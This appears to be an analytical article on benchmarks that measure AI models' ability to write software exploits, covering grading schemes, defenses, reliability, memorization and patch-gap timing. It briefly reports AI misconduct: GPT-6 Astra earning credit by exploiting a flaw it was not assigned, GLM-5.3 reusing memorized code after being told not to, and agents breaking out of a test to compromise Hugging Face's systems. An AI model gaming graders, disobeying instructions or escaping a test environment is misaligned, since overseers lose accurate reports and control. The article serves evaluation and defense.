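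Three Claude models from 2026 earned at least the lowest grade in almost the same share of trials: 80.0% for Mythos 5, 79.4% for Opus 5 and 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.1 earned the top grade 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. Opus 5 would appear slightly better than Mythos 5.1 if the models were compared only on how often they earned at least the lowest grade.

The other test starts from known crashes in Firefox 147, with some of the browser's defenses absent, and has only one intermediate grade. Opus 5 reached at least that grade in 87.2% of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but Opus 5 produced a full exploit in only 52.4%, against 88.4% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 therefore produced a full exploit in 60% of the trials that reached at least the intermediate grade, and Mythos 5 in 98%. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was still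 substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

Grading by stage is less clearly useful for websites. Lee and Brumley argue that exploiting a flaw in a web application is essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the database or doesn't. This is true of many web flaws, such as the missing permission check in BountyBench, but some web attacks combine several weaknesses.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* divides each of 100 web tasks into four steps and counts a task as solved only if the agent completes all four. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 solved tasks, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. This headline ranking leaves out partial progress, so it discards much of the information that grading provides. The tasks are private, and agents get no source code or hints, so the scores depend on finding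 flaws as well as exploiting them. The site's operators also sell similar tasks for training AI models.

### From 18 flaws to a perfect score

ExploitBench was appealing in May partly because no model had come close to finishing it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best models already scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. The two models could therefore look similar on those tests, whereas ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

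On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, less than four months after Lee and Brumley published the benchmark. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model in this area, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran its models without their production safeguards.

These percentages are the average share of flags a model earned across the 41 flaws, not the share of flaws it exploited. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company scores each flaw by counting the flags the model earned in at least one of five attempts and dividing by 16. Running the agent's own code counts as all 16.

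An average like this brings back some of the ambiguity the tiers were meant to remove. A model could score 78.5% by fully exploiting 21 flaws and earning every flag up to the edge of the sandbox on the other 20. It could also reach that score without fully exploiting any, because the flags below the last one are worth up to 94%.

The three lowest tiers contain nine flags, so a model that never got beyond the sandbox on a flaw can score at most 56% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have got beyond the sandbox on at least 21 flaws to average 78.5%, and the same calculation gives at least 13 for Opus 5. In May, GPT-5.5 had done so on two flaws and Opus 4.7 on none. OpenAI's scores come from five attempts, while the paper allowed three, which may explain some of the change but hardly all of it. The public models stuck at the sandbox in May were a good indication of which developers would get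 past it next.

A score of 100% is easier to interpret, because a model can get it only by running code on all 41 flaws. The model doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, though. A model that failed three runs in ten on every flaw would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts on all 41.

### What a saturated test still shows

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score shows that, under ExploitBench's conditions, it could gain full control of V8 in every task within five attempts. The V8 sandbox is therefore within reach of AI models, although in May one could have argued that it was beyond the public ones. The score can't show how far Astra's ability extends beyond these tasks, or whether a later model is better.

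Other measurements from the same test can still separate the leading models. One is the share of individual runs that succeed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%, which leaves room for improvement. A developer could also record how many turns or how much money a model needs, since Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried.

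In the May tests, Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run. Three runs at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. If the cost per exploited flaw drops to $50, many more people could afford to try, even if the percentage score stays the same. The test also remains useful for weaker models, including open-weight ones, that have not reached the ceiling.

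OpenAI doubts that Astra fully earned its 100% score. In one task, the model failed to write a working exploit for the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to gain control. The grader gave it full credit. The score therefore doesn't establish that Astra could exploit all 41 assigned flaws.

Lee and Brumley considered the risk that models would remember published exploits. Their changing values prevent an agent from simply reusing an old address, but the agent could still recall a method. They saw agents draw on general methods from training, much as human researchers do, and did not claim to have ruled out memorization in every case. Brumley's best counterexample to memorization is Mythos Preview's work on a flaw that had no public exploit.

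An exploit recalled from memory works just as well against an unpatched browser as one the model reasoned out, so for old flaws the high score reflects a real danger. The score is a much poorer guide to what a model would do with a newly disclosed flaw. OpenAI built a newer V8 test for this reason, and Astra scored 39.0% on it, though that test is also harder in other ways.

### One engine, known flaws and a patch

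All 41 flaws are in one program, V8. Brumley infers that models able to get this far against V8 can probably write full exploits for software with fewer defenses. This is plausible, but skill with V8 may not fully transfer to other software, because public research on V8 is unusually extensive and a model may have learned a lot from it. OpenAI also notes that ExploitBench uses V8 on its own rather than a complete Chrome browser.

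The choice of flaws probably makes success more likely too. Lee and Brumley took them from the V8 Exploit Tracker, a public list of flaws that have already drawn the attention of exploit writers. Many flaws that a model finds for itself will be useless to an attacker. In Anthropic's test on open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 caused a crash in most trials but took control of only 17 of roughly 830 targets. That low rate may be due to the model's limits, the flaws or both.

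ExploitBench supplies the patch, so it tests N-day exploitation. This is realistic because attackers can read V8's patches too. But the patch removes the work of finding the flaw, and many of the patches include a test that already triggers it in some basic way. This inflates the scores at the two lowest tiers, and they don't show how well a model would do with a zero-day.

Lee and Brumley also suggest using the tiers for defense. A company with hundreds of bug reports could have an agent try to exploit each flaw, then start by patching the ones where it got furthest. It seems sensible to move a report up the list because the agent got far, but much riskier to move one down because it didn't. In some cases, Mythos Preview went well beyond the stage that experienced researchers had thought achievable, and the next agent may be able to exploit a flaw that this year's could not.

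ExploitBench runs each exploit against one fixed version of V8 whose exact details the agent can study in advance. Lee and Brumley leave out weaponization, by which they mean only preparing the exploit for use in a real attack. They also leave out reliability, meaning whether the exploit would still work on a slightly different version or if the program's memory were arranged differently. They warn against reading the scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

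## Exploits that work against defenses and work repeatedly

An exploit that works once in a laboratory is only a demonstration. To use it on other people's computers, an attacker needs it to work repeatedly with the normal software defenses on.

ExploitBench keeps V8's defenses on throughout, so its scores can't show how much difference they make. ExploitGym ran many of its tasks both with and without defenses, which makes it possible to measure their effect.

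### ExploitGym with the defenses off

Wang and colleagues published ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, in May 2026. None of the earlier exploit-writing benchmarks they list had more than 200. Some of ExploitGym's tasks involve ordinary programs and code libraries from 161 open-source projects, and the others involve V8 and the kernel, or core, of Linux.

The agent gets the proof of vulnerability, the program's source code, the compiled program and a short description of the flaw, but not the patch. It then has two hours to write an exploit and run it against a separate copy of the program, which protects a newly generated secret. The attempt succeeds only if the agent submits the secret and the AI judge determines that it used the intended flaw.

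Each model had one attempt at each task in the main experiment, with the defenses off:

| Model | Exploited the intended flaw | Captured the secret by any route |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 13%. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it stopped sooner. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often stopped after concluding that the flaw couldn't be exploited. Its score of 7 probably understates what it could do if it kept working.

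The two-hour limit held back Mythos Preview more than Opus 4.6. Given six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Counting these longer runs, the models together exploited 239 of the 898 flaws. Nobody knows how many of the others are exploitable, so a perfect score may be impossible.

Cheng and colleagues, whose company ran the Mythos Preview trials, write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview also had a file of additional instructions. That file may explain some of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, though probably not much of its lead over the other models.

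### What the defenses change

Wang and colleagues then enabled two defenses for each kind of software and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. For ordinary programs, the defenses were memory randomization and a check for some kinds of memory corruption. For V8, they were memory randomization and the V8 sandbox. For Linux, they were randomization of the kernel's address and limits on which parts of the kernel an unprivileged user can reach.

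| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Other four models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The defenses stopped most of the exploits, and they stopped the weaker models almost completely. Mythos Preview exploited 1.3 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with the defenses off and 2.1 times as many with them on. In V8, GPT-5.4 built a full exploit from a crash that occurs only in a debug build, but it could not repeat this once the defenses were back on.

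Some of the drop from 157 successes to 45 may not be due to the defenses, because an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail on a retry. If Mythos Preview could repeat 70% of its successes with nothing changed, a second attempt at the 157 tasks would produce about 110 successes, and the defenses would explain only the drop from 110 to 45. The experiment needed a second set of runs with the defenses off to measure this effect, and Wang and colleagues don't report one.

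The count of 45 may also be too low, because the models retried only tasks they had already solved. It leaves out any flaw that Mythos Preview missed the first time but could have exploited on another attempt, so 45 of 898, or 5%, is best treated as a minimum.

Even that minimum depends heavily on which flaws the testers choose. With the V8 sandbox on, Mythos Preview fully exploited 44% of the flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym. ExploitBench allowed three attempts and supplied the patch, and exploit writers had already taken an interest in its flaws. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws came from automated fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues found that models exploited those less often than flaws reported by people. The 44% figure therefore can't be applied to browser flaws in general.

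Even with defenses on, the software in ExploitGym is not fully protected. ExploitGym runs V8 by itself rather than inside a complete browser, and it turns on only two defenses for each kind of software, fewer than a company's computers would normally have.

### Scores since May

Newer models have far higher scores on ExploitGym. In September 2026, OpenAI listed these:

- GPT-6 Astra: 42.4%
- Claude Fable 5.1: 30.4%
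- GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3%
- Claude Fable 5: 28.4%
- Claude Opus 5: 22.0%

GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted-access cybersecurity model that OpenAI released in November, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

These figures can't be compared directly with the results from May. GPT-5.5 exploited 13% of the flaws in the original study, but OpenAI reported 25.95% for it in June, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*. The model was nominally the same, so the test conditions must account for much of the difference. For its September runs, OpenAI used a revised version of the test with 869 tasks and limited how much text a model could produce instead of how long it could work.

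Astra's 42.4% still represents real progress. It is about 368 tasks, well above the 239 that all the models in the original study completed together. But OpenAI gives only one ExploitGym figure for each model and doesn't specify whether the defenses were on. They were probably off, since that is the benchmark's default. Astra's ExploitGym score with defenses on, which would be the most useful number for judging it, is therefore missing. Its perfect score on ExploitBench is not a substitute, because that benchmark doesn't cover Linux or ordinary programs.

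Memory of older flaws may also inflate ExploitGym scores. On the 20 recent V8 flaws in OpenAI's newer test, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Both scored far higher on the original ExploitBench, so models may also score lower on new flaws than they do on ExploitGym.

The revised ExploitGym also keeps agents offline during each run, partly to make it harder for them to break out of the test. In an incident at OpenAI earlier in 2026, agents working on ExploitGym compromised Hugging Face's systems.

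### The dispute over grading

ExploitBench came out four days after ExploitGym. In it, Lee and Brumley object to ExploitGym scoring each task as pass or fail, using an AI judge, leaving the defenses off by default and limiting runs by time.

Wang and colleagues concede that their score misses partial progress. Their use of an AI judge is easier to defend. The captured secret shows whether an exploit worked, so the judge decides only which flaw the agent used. They compared two judges with human experts on 58 successful runs. The judge using GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and the one using Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. For most of the models, both judges reviewed every captured secret. They agreed on 294 of 313, and people settled the rest.

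Only the Claude judge reviewed the results of the runs that Anthropic conducted. In the comparison, its only mistakes were giving credit to two of the 28 exploits that used a different flaw. If it made mistakes at the same rate on Mythos Preview's runs, about five of the 157 successes shouldn't count, which wouldn't change the ranking.

The judge's criterion matters more than its occasional errors. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 157 to 120 if only the intended flaw counts, but by 226 to 210 if any route to the secret does. A software maker deciding how urgently to patch a flaw needs the stricter count. Someone who runs an outdated program has more reason to care about the looser one, since an intruder can use whichever flaw works. Wang and colleagues are right to publish both.

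Lee and Brumley attribute the roughly eightfold variation in the number of turns models took in ExploitGym to its two-hour time limit. But Opus 4.7, which took the fewest turns, usually quit long before time ran out. The time limit is a real problem, but the models' speeds differed by much less than eightfold. Per minute of work, they ranged from about 2.1 calls for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5, a 2.6-fold difference. GLM-5.1 also used nearly all of its two hours on the average task, so the limit may well have hurt it.

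Their best objection is that ExploitGym switches the defenses off by default. Attackers rarely find them off, so the headline result of 157 describes an unusual situation, and the 45 with defenses on is closer to what defenders need to know. Wang and colleagues published both numbers, but later reports of ExploitGym scores have tended to give one percentage without mentioning defenses.

ExploitGym's simpler scoring lets it cover much more software. ExploitBench's checks are built into V8 and would have to be rebuilt for any other program, whereas testers can hide a secret behind almost any software. Lee and Brumley themselves call ExploitGym's method the better choice for measuring how many flaws lead to any kind of code execution.

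That breadth changes how GPT-5.5 compares with Mythos Preview. In ExploitBench's main setting, GPT-5.5 produced no full exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 18. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited more Linux kernel flaws than Mythos Preview, both with the defenses off (22 against 12) and with them on (8 against 3). A government that had tested only V8 would have seriously underestimated GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

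### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent is reliable if it writes a working exploit on most attempts, and an exploit is reliable if it works most of the times someone runs it. An attacker can make up for an unreliable agent by paying for more attempts in private, but an unreliable exploit will often fail on the victim's computer.

Most headline scores don't show how reliable the agent is. Lee and Brumley report that, among the 18 ExploitBench flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited at least once, the median was two successful runs in three. An agent that succeeds two-thirds of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in three runs, but a 30% chance of succeeding in all three.

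The median also leaves out the 23 flaws on which Mythos Preview never succeeded. A median of two successful runs across the other 18 flaws means between 28 and 44 successful runs in total. Mythos Preview therefore wrote a full exploit in between 23% and 36% of its 123 runs, compared with the headline figure of 44%, which is the share of flaws (18 of 41).

Newer models show the same kind of difference. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack tasks from the testing company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every run they completed.

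Three runs are too few to establish that a model is reliable. If a model succeeds in all *n* runs, the lowest success rate *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which

*p*^*n* = 0.05

For three successes in three runs, *p* is 37%, so a model that fails more often than it succeeds could still succeed in all three. For 50 successes in 50 runs, *p* is 94%.

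Xiao and colleagues ran a test of that size on 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with 50 trials for each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 trials on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. These results are the best public evidence of how consistently models perform at any stage of exploitation, but the task was to write a proof of vulnerability. For full exploits, the study ran only three trials per flaw.

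The reliability of finished exploits has received less attention. ExploitBench comes closest to measuring it, because it requires a capability to hold in all three randomized rounds. An exploit that works with probability *q* each time passes with probability *q*³, so one that works 90% of the time passes 73% of the time, and one that works half the time passes 12.5% of the time. Lee and Brumley conclude that exploits that pass should be reliable on the version tested. That is likely for most of them, but an agent can submit as often as it likes and keeps any credit it earns. With ten submissions, an exploit that works half the time has a 74% chance of passing at least once. Rerunning the final exploit after the agent finishes would give a better estimate of its reliability.

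ExploitGym doesn't measure how reliably an exploit works. The agent can reset the target and try again for up to two hours, and it only needs to capture the secret once, so an exploit that works on the first try counts the same as one that works on the fiftieth.

Cheng and colleagues explain that stability is often critical in exploits that people buy and sell. They describe a V8 flaw whose public exploits succeeded only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed and dismissed as too complex. The case shows that a model can sometimes beat experts on reliability, but not how often it does.

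### From patch to exploit in hours

Speed matters too, because an N-day exploit is useful mainly during the patch gap. Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models recent security patches and measured how long the models took to write exploits, with three trials per patch for each model. Anthropic turned its safeguards off for the study.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
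| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| What the agent could compare | Source code before and after the patch | Compiled programs before and after the patch |
| Flaws Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws Mythos Preview fully exploited | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |
| Best result from another model | 2 (Opus 4.8) | 0 |

In Firefox, a full exploit had to read a secret that ordinary JavaScript can't reach, and had to fail on the patched version. Mythos Preview wrote its first full exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These times come from the fastest successful trial on each flaw, and they appear to apply only if someone works on all the flaws at once. The agents attacked only the engine, so an attacker would still need a way past the browser's other protections.

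The Windows task was closer to a complete attack on one machine. The agent started with an ordinary user's rights and no source code, and had to gain full control of the system despite the kernel's built-in protections. All 21 flaws dated from after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized solutions. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, including the failed attempts.

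For comparison, GPT-5.5's runs on ExploitGym averaged $34.55 per task, or about $260 for each flaw it exploited. Part of the difference comes from the models' prices and the choice of flaws, but ExploitGym's defenses were turned off.

Xiao and colleagues did not time human experts on the same 39 patches, so their study doesn't show how much faster Mythos Preview is than a skilled person. They rely instead on historical intervals, such as WannaCry's 59 days, which show how long defenders used to have.

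It is more useful to compare these times with the speed of patching. Fixes for the Firefox flaws appeared in Mozilla's public code a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that is fairly quick by industry standards, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Even if an attacker took ten times as long as Mythos Preview did, all the Firefox exploits would be ready in five days. So the conclusion that defenders need to patch faster doesn't depend on the exact times.

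Two of the study's other claims go further than its evidence. Xiao and colleagues write that one person working alone, with no specialized expertise, can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. The Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon, and no inexperienced person took part. Specialists chose the flaws, prepared the files and built the system that checked the results. A beginner might manage with much less help, but the study didn't test that.

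The study also suggests that Microsoft may need to change how it rates flaws. Microsoft had considered exploitation unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. It also fully exploited at least one of the 14, rated "Exploitation Unlikely", which is more relevant to the ratings than triggering a flaw. One counterexample is a reason to check the ratings, but it doesn't show that they are generally wrong.

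### Other versions and other machines

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the N-day study all let the agent develop its exploit against the exact version of the software it will attack. This could matter a great deal for operating systems. Wang and colleagues note that a small change in the Linux kernel's version or settings can require a different exploit, and that many kernel flaws depend on timing the attacker can't fully control.

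The Windows study took a small step in this direction. Xiao and colleagues ran each finished exploit on a fresh virtual machine, which rules out exploits that worked only because of something left over from development. But the fresh machine had the same version of Windows, and the study doesn't report how often each exploit would work over repeated runs.

One example from OpenAI suggests that a model can adapt its own exploit to a version of the software with more defenses. In a supervised test, GPT-6 Astra spent 29 hours finding new flaws in a browser and building an exploit from them. Experts then discovered that the browser lacked some of the defenses in the official release, so the exploit evidently wasn't ready to use against ordinary users. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt it to the official release, and Astra did so in another 12 hours.

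Stability would be simple to test properly. Testers would run the agent's finished exploit many times on several versions of the software, using machines with different hardware and workloads, and record how often it worked and how often it crashed the target. This would add little to the cost of a benchmark, because running a finished exploit is far cheaper than having a model write one. A hundred successes in a hundred runs would establish a success rate of at least 97% for the conditions tested. The crash count would also help testers judge how likely defenders are to notice the attack.

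## Tests on real systems with no planted flaw

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the N-day study all specify which flaw the agent should attack. Someone trying to steal the insurance company's customer database would first have to find a flaw that they could exploit to reach it. Irregular built FrontierCyber in 2026 to test the whole attack, from finding a flaw to reaching the goal. Its agents get a goal and a real product to attack, but no guidance on where to look.

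### The case for keeping the two together

A model may have memorized the answer to a test built on published flaws, as GPT-6 Astra did when it recalled a different flaw in ExploitBench. Planting a new flaw in well-known code doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may have memorized the original code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory.

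That figure overstates how many successes depended on memory. In some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Still, the problem is hard to remove. Cutting off the internet doesn't erase what a model learned in training, and Pogorelec reports that in separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code after Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

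Some benchmark designers try to measure how much a model's results could depend on its memory of published flaws. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests the stages of an authorized break-in separately, compares the disclosure dates of its 291 flaws with the date when each model's training data ended. Depending on the model, between 94 and 219 of the flaws were still unpublished at that date or had no entry in the public catalogue of flaws. *PentestEval* concludes that earlier exposure alone is unlikely to explain its results. That is reasonable for the model with 219 such flaws, but for the one with 94, about two-thirds of the flaws could have been in the training data. This share grows as new models are trained on more recent data, because the list of flaws stays the same.

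*VEX-Bench* (2026) checks this more directly. It gave models the beginnings of texts from the public code projects behind the benchmark and found no meaningful evidence that they could complete them from memory. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but weaker evidence against recall of a technique, which is the kind of memory Astra used.

Testing models on newly written programs prevents them from relying on memory of old flaws. In SRE-Bench, which OpenAI used to test Astra, models must work out what a compiled program does without its source code, and all 19 programs were developed privately. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. Memory of old flaws therefore can't be the whole reason for Astra's lead over Sol, at least in reverse engineering. But a private program has no users, so breaking it doesn't show that anyone's computer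 is in danger.

The other argument for joint tests is that many real flaws are useless to an attacker. Most programs include components that other people wrote, and a flaw in a component often has no effect on the program that contains it. This is common enough that *VEX-Bench* tests whether models can recognize it. A model must decide whether a known flaw in a component makes the program vulnerable and, if not, which of four reasons explains why. A model that finds or exploits a hundred flaws in isolated components may therefore have found far fewer ways to attack real systems. Requiring an agent to reach a security goal on a product people use avoids this problem, because the agent can't do it with a flaw that doesn't affect the product.

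### How FrontierCyber works

Irregular defines each challenge by an environment, an objective and a configuration. The environment is the system the agent attacks, such as a physical phone, a router, a database or an image library running inside a file-processing service. The objective might be to read a protected file, run code, or keep access to a device after it restarts. The configuration fixes where the agent starts and what tools, information and time it has. In one phone challenge, the agent starts with access to the browser and has to reach the owner's contacts.

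The agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that it can get only by reaching the objective, like the flag in a capture-the-flag puzzle. Small details of the setup matter because one extra app or changed setting may open or close a way in.

Irregular deliberately includes some older versions of software with known flaws, so some challenges don't require a zero-day. It labels these separately because they test N-day exploitation. The total number of solved challenges is therefore not a count of new flaws.

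Irregular predicts how hard each challenge is from factors such as how thoroughly experts have already searched the code, how strong the defenses are and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. It sorts the challenges into four levels: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

An agent that falls short of the goal can still get credit for partial progress, which Irregular detects by placing markers in the environment. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so the testers install one with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reached the phone's contacts.

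### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, Irregular reported how the two OpenAI models did on the same version of the suite:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Irregular also estimated that, across all its test suites, each Astra success cost about a third as much as a Sol success, assuming both models had the same price per unit of text.

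Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, though both models' rates should fall as the level rises if the difficulty predictions were accurate. The levels evidently capture some difference in difficulty, since Astra did far better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but the line between Medium and Hard doesn't seem to mean much. Astra's 39% solve rate on Hard challenges is therefore weaker evidence of expert ability than it sounds.

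The zeros at the Elite level come from only seven challenges, according to OpenAI. If these were no harder for Sol than the Hard ones, it would have had about a 27% chance of failing all seven (0.83^7), so its zero is almost no evidence that they are harder. For Astra, the same calculation gives about 3% (0.61^7). The Elite challenges probably are harder for Astra, but seven failures are still reasonably consistent with a success rate as high as 35%.

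The solved challenges differ greatly in how seriously they would affect users. According to Irregular, Astra found a new flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code with the database server's privileges on the latest release. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a flaw that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them, which is a real but much smaller breach. In a third case, Astra used a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, but the testers had turned off the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape. Even a joint test can therefore stop short of a complete attack, depending on the goal its designers set.

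Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its strongest protections in place.

### OpenAI's tests on fresh flaws and hardened software

OpenAI ran its own tests to find out how much Astra's scores owed to memory and whether it could break well-protected software.

For the first question, it used its newer V8 test, whose 20 flaws were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The agent is still given a specific flaw, so the test measures exploitation separately from discovery, without contamination from training data. The sevenfold gap between Astra's 39.0% and Sol's 5.5% is partly due to a 300-turn limit that held Sol back. OpenAI notes that Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits, which makes the gap a little over threefold.

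Astra's drop from 100% on the old flaws to 39.0% on the new ones is not a reliable measure of contamination, because several other things changed too. The new test includes official releases of Chrome as well as V8, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not be exploitable at all under its conditions. The scoring also seems to differ. The old test counts the best of five attempts, while the new score works out to 7.8 of 20 flaws, which suggests an average over repeated runs. A fair estimate of contamination would need old and new flaws of similar difficulty, tested and scored in the same way.

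Astra also wrote longer exploits that used two zero-days it had not been given. A capable enough agent can find new flaws without being asked, so a test of exploitation can end up testing discovery too.

For the second question, OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong protections. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra's browser exploit, which it eventually adapted to the official release, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI cited these results when it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in its safety framework.

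These strong results show that Astra can do this, but not how often, because OpenAI gives no success rate for either target. Astra also had the source code of both targets, which an attacker would lack for many commercial products.

Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, measures success rates on more targets. Its 22 challenges use software that runs untrusted code, reads files or filters outgoing network traffic, and all but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten challenges and Sol on one. OpenAI doesn't rely on this software alone to keep attackers out, so the scores are better evidence of whether a model can break through a first layer of defense than of whether it can break into a complete system.

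Until OpenAI or Irregular publishes more, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's browser and operating system results conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra broke no fully hardened target. Neither organization names its targets or defines "hardened" precisely, so they may have tested different levels of protection. OpenAI also let Astra work on a single target for many hours, which may help explain the apparent conflict.

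### What joining the tasks costs

Like any combined score, a joint score doesn't separate a model's ability to find flaws from its ability to exploit them. A model that succeeds in 15% of challenges might find a usable flaw in 15% of them and exploit it every time, or find one in every challenge and exploit it 15% of the time.

A score of zero is even less informative. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved no FrontierCyber challenges. Yet it solved three smaller, well-defined tasks that required multi-step exploitation, and it got as far as running code in some challenges it didn't complete. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 had the technical skill but couldn't sustain a long series of dependent steps, which the FrontierCyber score could not have shown. Partial credit helps, but experts have to interpret much of it, which brings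 back some of the judgment that the hidden value was supposed to remove.

Changing targets also make scores harder to compare over time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an earlier evaluation, found that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10%. The same model later solved 34 of 226, or 15%. The suite had gained 29 challenges, but if Sol's results on the others had stayed the same, it would have had to solve 15 of the new ones. That is a much higher rate than before, so something else probably changed as well, such as the harness or the software versions. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's earlier one would suggest that Astra was four times as successful, but the proper comparison, with Sol's later score, gives two and a half times.

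The result of a run can depend on the hour it starts. In one of the earlier challenges, Sol got its first lead from a bug fix that the software's developers had published 55 minutes before the run began. Sol reached the goal about five hours after the fix appeared, while users had to wait four days for the release that contained it. Irregular rightly treats this as a warning about the patch gap. But if the run is used as a test of discovery, Sol had a clue that a model tested the day before would not have had.

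Finally, outsiders can't check the most important results when they come out. Irregular and OpenAI are rightly withholding the details of Astra's zero-days while the makers of the affected products prepare fixes. In the meantime, readers have to trust the testers about how serious the flaws are and whether they were new. Both testers have an interest in the results, since Irregular's *Publications* lists joint work with the AI developers whose models it evaluates, and OpenAI was reporting on its own product.

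The secrecy is usually temporary. Irregular's tests found three zero-days in the open-source programs Soft Serve and QuickJS, and it wrote about them in December 2025, after the developers had patched them. But once the details are public, the challenge becomes an N-day task and can no longer test discovery. The wait is shorter when an organization tests its own systems, because it can fix the flaws itself. AISI did this when it spent two weeks using AI models to look for insecure settings in a staging copy of its research platform. No one else can rerun that test, though, so it's more useful for securing a platform than for comparing models.

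### What each design can answer

Joint tests are most informative when a model succeeds. Astra's database exploit shows that, given only a goal, it can produce a working attack on a current product, which no score on known flaws could establish. Failure shows much less, because the model may have lacked any of several abilities, or there may have been no practical way to attack the system.

When a test supplies the flaw, failure tends to be more informative than success. Success may depend on memory or on help that an attacker wouldn't have. But a model that can't exploit a flaw even with a description and a crashing input is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided in similar software. It still might, because an agent that chooses its own target can look for an easier flaw, much as Mythos Preview did on some ExploitGym tasks.

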